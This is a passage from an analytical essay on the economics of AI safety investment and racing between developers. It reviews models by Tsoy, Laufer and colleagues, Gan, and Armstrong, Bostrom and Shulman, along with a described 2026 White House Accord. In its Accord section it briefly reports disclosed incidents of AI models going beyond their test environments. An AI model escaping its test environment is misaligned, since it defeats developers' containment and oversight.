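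More recent economic theory supports the concern. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that companies may release AI too early even when the timing that would maximise their joint profit is also best for society. A company may also wait too long, hoping to learn from its rivals' experiments without paying for them. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, describes a related model in which companies race to develop advanced AI and a reward for being first could discourage care.

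### Competition between a developer's customers

Competition can also increase safety spending. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that supplies one AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in a chatbot. The chatbot might give a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the model, the agency pays for such accidents, through fines or a damaged reputation, and the developer does not. The companies act in this order:

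1. The developer decides how much to spend on safety, for example on training data that teach the model not to give legal advice.
2. The developer bargains with each agency over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell and compete for travellers.

Each agency has a target for the total amount of safety training and adds whatever the developer has left undone:

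Agency's own training = target − n^ρ

Here n is the number of training examples the developer has collected. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's general examples suit an agency less well than the agency's own. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and an agency's target is 300 examples. If the developer collects 10,000 examples, they are worth 100 of the agency's own, so the agency adds 200. If the developer collects 40,000, they are worth 200 and the agency adds 100. The total stays at 300 until the developer has collected 90,000 examples. Beyond that point, the agency adds nothing and the total rises.

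Competition raises the amount of safety training each agency aims for. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, partly by taking bookings from other agencies. Those bookings are a gain for the agency but only a transfer within the industry. Tsoy's formulas imply that with five agencies whose services are moderately similar, a dollar saved on each booking is worth about 2.3 times as much to the agency as to the industry. If doubling safety training halves the cost of accidents, each agency would aim for about 50 percent more training than would maximise the industry's profit.

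Agencies can invest more than the industry would like without investing too much, because when their costs fall, travellers pay lower prices. Counting that benefit, the same five agencies invest slightly too little, while ten would invest slightly too much. Tsoy's main calculation still omits the direct harm that accidents do to travellers.

The developer has a different problem, because the fee gives it only part of the gain from its safety work. If it has the same bargaining power as the agencies and charges a flat subscription, it pays for all of its training data but receives half of what the agencies gain. With ρ at 0.5, and as long as the agencies still add some training, it collects only a quarter of the examples that would maximise the industry's profit. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more, but each bargains separately, after the developer has decided how much to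 invest.

This underinvestment doesn't always make the chatbots less safe. If the agencies add enough safety training to reach their target, the chatbots end up just as safe, but each agency pays for training that the developer could have provided to all of them more cheaply. Safety suffers only if a better-paid developer would have gone beyond the agencies' target. That is more likely when the developer has many customers, since one improvement to the model benefits all of them.

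Tsoy also finds that if a regulator moves some of the existing liability from the agencies to the developer, safety and profits stay the same, because the developer passes the cost on through higher fees. This result assumes that whoever is liable can pay. If a small agency would go bankrupt after a serious accident, moving the liability to a richer developer could increase spending on safety, because the developer would have to pay for harm that the agency couldn't cover. Adding new liability can also increase investment if safety work can prevent most accidents, but it reduces profits and could slow the use of AI.

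The model covers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, and excludes catastrophic risk. Its formula for these errors also appears in the Gordon and Loeb model of security spending. It therefore doesn't show that a developer whose AI could help someone make a biological weapon will invest enough in preventing that. A customer such as a travel agency has little reason to pay for this protection, and the developer can't bargain for a share of a benefit that none of its customers receive.

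### Rules that let a developer do less

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a safety rule for companies that build on a general-purpose AI system can make the final product less safe. In the paper's model, the system's developer works on safety first, and an application company then adds to it. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much safety costs four times as much.

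The table uses their simplest case with an equal split of revenue. It assumes that each full unit of safety brings in $100 million, and that a company which provides a full unit alone spends $100 million.

| Rule | Developer adds | Application company adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Application company's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | $18.75 million | $18.75 million |
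| Application company must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | $24.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and application company 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | $25 million | $25 million |

Without a rule, the developer contributes to safety because a safer product earns more. Once the law requires the application company to reach a safety level of 0.49, the developer can contribute nothing and still share the revenue from a product that is almost as safe as before. The application company does all the safety work because making a small profit is better than leaving the market. In the published example, the two companies also bargain over how to split the revenue. Both then contribute, but the product still ends up at 0.49.

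A drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is trivial, but the same formulas allow larger drops. With an equal split, a minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety from 0.50 to 0.38, almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 would have no effect, because the developer would earn more by contributing as before. A minimum above 0.50 can't reduce safety, because the product has to be safer than it was without the rule.

When the regulator sets suitable minimums for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. The companies could agree to the same levels without a rule, but once the developer had done its part, the application company would earn more by adding only 0.25 than by adding the 0.5 it promised. The developer expects this, so it also does less. This may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

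In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares a rule that covers only application companies to one that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks. He adds that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. The EU's AI Act covers both general-purpose AI developers and companies that build applications, so it isn't one-sided in the way Laufer describes, though it could still be too weak at one of the two levels.

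Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to the simpler way Laufer and colleagues treat costs, competition and bargaining. Companies that build on an AI model also respond differently in the two papers when its developer makes it safer. Tsoy's travel agencies do less safety work as the developer does more, until they do none. A modest minimum doesn't change their behaviour because they already meet it. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the application company adds the same 0.25 whatever the developer does, so the developer's safety work makes the product safer and earns the developer money. A minimum weakens the link between that work and those gains.

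When a developer releases a safer version of its model, researchers could check whether the companies that use it cut back their own testing. If they do, a modest rule for those companies is probably harmless. If they don't, regulators should worry more that such a rule will lead the developer to do less safety work.

### When newcomers face lower expectations

Public pressure can raise the return on safety for a well-known company, which has more reputation to lose than a newcomer. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows how this difference can help the newcomer compete. In the model, each company divides its training data between examples that make its AI more useful and examples that make it safer. A company that is too unsafe damages its reputation, but the public and regulators hold the established company to a stricter limit, so it has to devote more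 of its data to safety.

Under these assumptions, a newcomer with a limited amount of data can match an established company with an unlimited amount. Jagadeesan and colleagues also use a figure from research on language models to estimate how quickly the newcomer's need for data grows as the established company gets more. If nobody expects any safety from the newcomer, and the established company is already fairly large, then when the established company's data grow 16-fold, the newcomer needs only 8 times as much as before. Beyond a certain size, the established company's extra data make almost no difference to how much the newcomer needs.

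The newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly as expectations become more equal. Suppose the established company has unlimited data, and the newcomer, with its laxer limit, would perform slightly better if it did too. Halving that potential lead multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about 8, or by about 15 when the lead is already small.

So a reputation for safety can hurt a company as well as help it. Scrutiny makes the established company more careful, but it also helps less careful competitors take its customers. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that this could become a race to the bottom on safety. A start-up with few assets has a similar advantage in court, because it can't lose more than it owns.

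The danger depends on how much usefulness a company gives up for safety. If safeguards reduce usefulness on ordinary work as little as Claude Fable 5.2's test results suggest, a newcomer gains little by leaving them out. The model also assumes that everyone chooses the best-performing product, and it doesn't cover whether the newcomer survives. A newcomer that succeeds will probably attract the same scrutiny.

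Exempting small companies from safety rules therefore makes it easier to enter the market, but some customers may move to less safe products. As with pacing rules, a threshold based on what a model can do would avoid part of this problem.

### Whether rules can reveal profitable safety work

The companies in the examples so far have known which safety work pays. Michael Porter, a business scholar at Harvard, argued in 1991 that companies often don't, and that strict environmental rules can make them more competitive by pushing them to look for improvements. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis.

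*Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (Porter and van der Linde, 1995) gives the example of Raytheon, an American electronics and defence company that had to stop cleaning its circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists first thought this would be impossible, but they found a reusable cleaning agent that improved average quality and lowered costs. The paper also cites a study in which only one of 181 measures to prevent waste at chemical plants raised costs overall.

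Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) replied in *Tightening Environmental Standards* that a company doesn't need a rule to make a profitable change, so a change it hasn't already made is probably not worth the cost. They accepted that companies sometimes overlook opportunities, but thought Porter and van der Linde had chosen favourable cases. Managers at several of the companies that Porter and van der Linde had praised told them that a rule occasionally paid for itself, but that environmental regulation as a whole was a significant net cost. Official American estimates put the savings at about 2 percent of the country's spending on pollution control.

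In the worked example, Palmer, Oates and Portney would expect the company to be spending $100 million already, so any stricter rule would reduce its profit. Porter and van der Linde might expect it to have overlooked some good projects and to be spending only $49 million, for a net gain of $91 million. A rule that made it spend $100 million would then raise its net gain to $100 million. Even if the rule made it spend $169 million, the company would be no worse off than before, and society's net gain would rise from $371 million to $611 million. Beyond $169 million the company would be worse off than when it started, though the best level of spending for society would still be $900 million.

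Later evidence on pollution mostly supports Palmer, Oates and Portney on cost. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) found that stricter air-quality rules reduced productivity at surviving polluting plants by about 2.6 percent. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed two decades of research and found good evidence that environmental rules lead to innovation, but mixed evidence on whether the innovation makes up for the cost.

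But companies do overlook some profitable improvements. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) describes a consulting experiment at textile plants near Mumbai, where productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year. Many owners had not known about the new practices or had doubted that they would be profitable. Because the advice was meant to raise productivity, the experiment does not show that safety rules are a good way to find such improvements.

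The random inspections in California are a closer test of safety rules. They reduced injuries without detectable harm to business, which fits Porter's view, but the study didn't measure profit and could have missed a modest cost.

A rule is therefore most likely to pay for itself at a company that has barely looked at AI governance, such as a bank that has never listed its AI systems and may be paying for two that do the same job. A frontier developer with its own safety researchers has probably found most of the safety work that increases its profit. Requiring it to protect people who are not its customers will usually reduce its profit, so regulators should justify such a rule by the harm it prevents.

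## Why companies may still race when some safety pays

A company that earns money from safety can still be in a hurry, because a month of extra testing may please its customers but also gives a rival a month to get ahead. Several economic models that quantify this tradeoff suggest that profits from safety could slow a race somewhat, but that most of these profits don't reward a company for waiting.

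### Trading care for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a very simple race. Several teams try to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each has a fixed level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1:

Score = skill − care

The team with the highest score wins. The probability of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of care, regardless of how careful the losers were.

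Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and each wants only to win without a disaster. If one team is 0.3 ahead in skill, it takes 0.3 of full care, because if it took any more, a rival that took none could win. The risk of disaster is then 70 percent. If each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average lead is one third and the average risk is 67 percent.

If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, both choose half the maximum level of care. At that level, a little more care improves the winner's chance of avoiding disaster by as much as it reduces the team's chance of winning. The same reasoning gives the risk for more than two teams.

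| Teams | Risk if nobody knows any team's skill | Risk if everybody knows every team's skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the leader's margin over the next team is usually smaller. Letting teams see each other's progress also increases the danger, because a team that sees a rival close behind takes much less care, and close races are more common than large leads.

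Teams take more care when skill varies more, since a small cut in care then rarely decides who wins. They also take more care when they mind losing less. With two teams and no information, both would take full care if each valued the other's safe success half as much as its own.

### One more month of delay

Gan (2026) asks in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* when a frontier developer would accept one more month of delay. The race starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between serving customers and research that makes its models more capable.

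A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them. Delay can make one less likely because safety knowledge builds up in the meantime. In Gan's main example, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would have been. But delay also means spending more months with models that are already dangerous. The monthly danger adds up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe is:

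P = 1 − e^(−H)

If there is no catastrophe, every developer keeps a stake, B, and one of them also wins a prize, Π, such as leadership of the market. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A racing developer accepts another month of delay if:

V ≥ N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

Under a common rule, which sets the same pace for everyone, the developers together would accept it if:

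V ≥ r

- V is the value of a month, meaning how much the cumulative hazard falls if every developer takes one month longer.
- N is the number of developers.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the cost of receiving the same money a month later.
- κ measures how much a head start matters. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ.
- π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, or Π / (Π + N·B).

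The main example has three developers, with r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. The right-hand side of the racing condition, which Gan calls the hurdle, is then 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule, the hurdle is 0.25 percent a month.

Suppose V, the hazard that three developers would remove if they all waited, is 6 percent. A developer that waits alone removes only a third of it, because the other two carry on as before. This raises its expected value by about 2 percent. But it loses 0.25 percent by getting its money later and 2.5 percent because its odds of winning the prize fall, so it doesn't wait. If all three wait, they remove the full 6 percent, nobody's odds change, and each loses only the 0.25 percent from the delay.

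| Case | Computing used for capability research | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, but a head start doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
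| Common rule that can delay the end by 12 months at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing competition for the prize closes 91 percent of the gap between 75 and 6 percent if it is done first, but only 39 percent if each developer already counts all the danger that its own research creates. Competing for the prize and ignoring danger make each other worse, because a developer that ignores two thirds of the danger will take a bigger risk for the same prize.

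### How far to trust the numbers

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers use half their computing for capability research, then chose the value of κ that would make them do so. The calculation therefore shows how strong competition would have to be for developers to race that fast despite such a large risk, but it can't show that competition is that strong.

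If the assumed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, a racing developer's hurdle is 1.7 percent a month, still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. A common rule would then reduce the risk to 3.8 percent. If the assumed risk is below about 12 percent, the prize isn't needed to explain the race, because impatience and the danger that falls on others would be enough to push developers past 50 percent. In surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, the median estimates are 5 to 10 percent, though the researchers weren't asked about a race at full speed.

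The common rule in the model also isn't the best policy for society, because it maximises the developers' joint value. That leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and the benefit of getting new medicines sooner. A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a complete stop, and few governments would choose that without considering what the public would lose.

The model also leaves out revenue from customers, which matters most when a rule requires more safety work. If every developer had to use 25 percent of its computing for safety, five times the usual share, the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. Developers would respond to the lower risk by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing. Interpolating between Gan's other results suggests that the risk would have been about 46 percent if they had stayed at 50, so the extra capability research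 cancels roughly a quarter of the reduction in risk.

But 25 and 75 add up to 100, which leaves no computing power to serve customers. A real developer needs revenue from customers to pay for its chips, so it would probably speed up less than this. The rule would then reduce the risk by more than the model predicts.

### What a private return to safety changes

Suppose safety work wins each developer long-term contracts that double its stake, B, and that it keeps no matter who wins the prize. The prize's share of the industry's value, π, then falls from one half to one third, and a racing developer's hurdle falls from about 8.3 to 5.8 percent a month. Judging by Gan's other cases, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to a little under 60 percent. However, the developer's hurdle would still be 23 times the hurdle under a common rule.

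Doubling a company's stake is also far more than the gains found for certification. Announcing an information security certificate raised share prices by under 1 percent, and the gain in Tobin's Q at American manufacturers with quality certificates was only about 17 percent. The table shows the formula's results for gains of about these sizes, along with some other changes.

| Change from the main example | Racing developer's hurdle (% a month) |
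| --- | --- |
| None | 8.3 |
| Stake rises by 1 percent | 8.2 |
| Stake rises by 17 percent | 7.7 |
| Stake doubles | 5.8 |
| Prize doubles instead | 10.8 |
| Each month of delay earns the developer 1 percent of its value | 5.3 |
| Common rule | 0.25 |

A larger stake slows a developer only by giving it more to lose in a catastrophe, so money earned from safety has the same effect as money earned from selling advertisements. The hurdle never falls below 0.75 percent, however large the stake, because each developer still ignores the danger to the other two.

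Some returns to safety would speed up the race. Suppose the government plans to give one huge contract to the first developer whose most capable model passes a safety test. Developers would take the test seriously, but they would also hurry more, because the contract would add to the prize for arriving first. If the contract doubled that prize, the hurdle would rise to 10.8 percent. The test would still be useful if it caught dangerous models.

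The return that would slow a race most directly is one that grows with each month of waiting, for example if customers paid more for a model because its developer had tested it for longer. If each month of delay earned a developer a gain of g, as a share of its value, the condition would become:

V ≥ N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π − N·g

g would have to be about 2.7 percent a month to lower the hurdle to its level under a common rule. For a company worth $380 billion, as Anthropic was in February 2026, that is about $10 billion per month of delay. No evidence on customers' behaviour suggests they would pay such a premium.

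A similar calculation is more encouraging for the simpler race in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where each unit of care reduces a team's speed by one unit. If better tools halved that loss of speed, three teams with no information about skill would take two thirds of full care instead of one third, and the risk would fall from 67 to 33 percent. Some safety work may slow companies less, such as training that also makes a model easier to sell. The delay from months of testing for rare and dangerous abilities is harder to reduce.

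Certification mostly adds to what a developer has at stake. It does little to slow a race, because a developer can keep its certificate while using half of its computing for capability research. Customers' requirements could do more. If every hospital refused to buy a model without three months of independent tests, every supplier would have to wait, and none would fall behind its competitors by doing so. This would work like a common rule, but only for the harms hospitals worry about.

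### How people behave in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people race each other in a game. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

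Unsafe choices also put a player who won or tied at risk of a setback. This risk grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Both predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and a separate test of their attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players.

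The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. Players had 83 to 90 percent higher odds of choosing unsafe development in the round after an opponent did, at least when the race was level.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of that player making an unsafe choice by 26 percent in one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048) and by 21 percent in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates go slightly in the opposite direction, so a lead didn't seem to make them more careful. Since the researchers found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

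Unlike in a race between AI companies, the setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk. If people take that many risks when they bear all the harm themselves, they may take more when others share it. But a company has lawyers, a board and months to think, while these players made quick decisions for small sums. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that policy should reduce competitive pressure, but every group faced the same competition, so the experiment can't show how much that would help.

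### Whether it helps to see what rivals are doing

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, information makes teams less careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In Gan's summary, two companies choose how fast to advance while a common danger threatens both, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

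The difference probably comes from whether the companies can respond to each other over time. In a race with a single decision, a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by taking less care. When a race continues for years, a company that can see its rival keeping to a slow pace can safely do the same, and can speed up if the rival cheats. The laboratory players behaved a bit like this, as they were more likely to switch to safe development after their opponent chose safely. Publishing how capable each company's models are could therefore make a race worse if the companies have no agreement on pace, but make an agreement easier to keep if they have one.

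Fudenberg and Koh also find that companies can race forever when the danger is low but not when it is high. In Gan's model, a high danger slows developers down but doesn't stop the race, because each developer still counts only its own share of the harm. Both papers imply that racing depends heavily on how dangerous companies believe it is. A developer that thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely has little reason to wait, whatever its competitors do.

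The models broadly agree that a more divided industry is riskier. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows that when more companies share a fixed amount of resources, the industry puts a larger share of those resources into speed. In Gan's model, each new developer brings its own computing resources. Each developer races harder if newcomers don't change the total danger at a given pace. If each newcomer adds its own danger, developers may race less hard, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one to five developers.

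These calculations leave out the higher prices and concentration of power that a monopoly could bring, so they don't mean that governments should welcome one.

### When one company slows down

A company that slows down alone reduces the danger it creates, and its rivals may slow down a little too. The next table shows what happens in Gan's model when one of three developers limits its capability research. The last column follows from the paper's formulas but isn't in the paper.

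| Limit on capability research | Rivals' research share | Risk if one developer keeps to the limit | Risk if all three do | Chance that the lone developer wins the prize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 15% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

The lone developer achieves 27 to 30 percent of the risk reduction that the same limit would bring if it applied to everyone, but its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 percent to between 1 and 19 percent. A developer that cares only about profit wouldn't accept this, but one that cares about preventing catastrophe for its own sake might, especially with the 10 percent limit.

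When one of N developers slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times as large as each developer's other stake. For three developers, that threshold is three times, which is exactly the ratio in the main example. If profitable safety work doubled everyone's stake, the prize would be only 1.5 times as large as the stake, and rivals would respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up slightly. A private return to safety could therefore make every company more careful while giving each of them less reason to follow a competitor that slows down.

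The model leaves out ways one company might persuade others, such as the "race to the top" that Anthropic hopes for. A company that shows that a slower pace is workable might also make a law more likely.

### The White House Accord

The American government has so far relied on companies' own promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls:

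- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should also make sure that its models don't break into other people's systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
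- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The two-page text leaves open turning the measures into law, but for now the companies face no penalties for breaking them. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

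One advantage of the Accord is that it covers several leading American developers at once, so a signatory that pays for auditors doesn't fall behind the others that do the same. It also addresses incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had already disclosed, in which models went beyond their test environments. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves questions unanswered.

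Some safety work does not conflict with innovation, but a month's delay does if it lets a competitor release first. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", but Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so it has less reason than most to want them to slow down.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues in Duball's report that reducing the harm from AI requires liability, regulation and a change in the race.

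Gan criticizes the Accord for setting no limit on speed, so each developer gains as much as before from going faster and faces the same hurdle of 8.3 percent a month. A company could comply with all four layers while using half of its computing for capability research. Making the Accord law would add penalties but wouldn't change this.

That criticism seems right about speed, but the Accord could still reduce risk by making companies do more safety work. The fall from 75 to 53.6 percent in the model gives some idea of what a very large increase could achieve. But the Accord doesn't require any particular amount of safety work, and when the chemical industry's Responsible Care program made outside certification compulsory, it had no significant effect on accidents.

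Companies also don't have to publish the audit results. A hospital that wants to buy from the most careful developer can't use the results to choose one, so the audits do little to increase the private return to safety. Publishing even a short summary of each audit would help. The auditors could also be useful if governments later limit the pace of development, because somebody will have to check how each company uses its computing power.

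### Rules that bind every company

A common rule works in the model because it keeps everyone's relative position the same, and coordinated pacing appeals to Amodei for the same reason. In Gan's main example, even a rule that delayed the end of the race by at most 12 months would cut the risk from 75 to 47 percent, a larger reduction than a fivefold increase in safety computing achieves without a limit on speed.

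Open publication would have a similar effect in theory. If every developer published its findings about capabilities immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research because that research would advance everyone's models. Developers would then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Gan accepts that real publication falls well short of this. Companies would delay it or keep some research private, and foreign competitors would read the findings too.

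Foreign competitors are also a problem for a common rule. The model covers only one country's developers, and an American limit wouldn't bind a Chinese company. If that company were far behind, the limit would do American developers little harm for a while. If it were close, American developers would be in much the same position as the lone developer in the table above.

Competition law could also prevent companies from agreeing to slow their research, because they are competitors. Gan notes that even the Accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. A law that set the pace of research would largely avoid this problem, as long as the companies didn't use it as an excuse to discuss prices.

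Companies would also be tempted to cheat. Suppose three developers must keep capability research at 10 percent, and one secretly goes back to 50 percent. By Gan's formulas, it finishes about 10 months before the others, and its chance of winning the prize rises from 33 to 52 percent. But cheating also makes a catastrophe more likely, which reduces the value of winning, so the developer's expected value rises by only about 5 percent. A fine larger than that gain would deter cheating if regulators always caught it. If they caught it half the time, the fine would need to be about 10 percent of expected value.

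A stricter rule is much harder to enforce. If the limit were 0.06 percent, a developer that secretly went up to 5 percent would increase its expected value by about 70 percent, because its rivals would be making almost no progress. Even a fine that took half of the company's value wouldn't deter it. A government that can't yet measure how companies use their computing would therefore do better to start with a moderate limit and tighten it as inspections improve.
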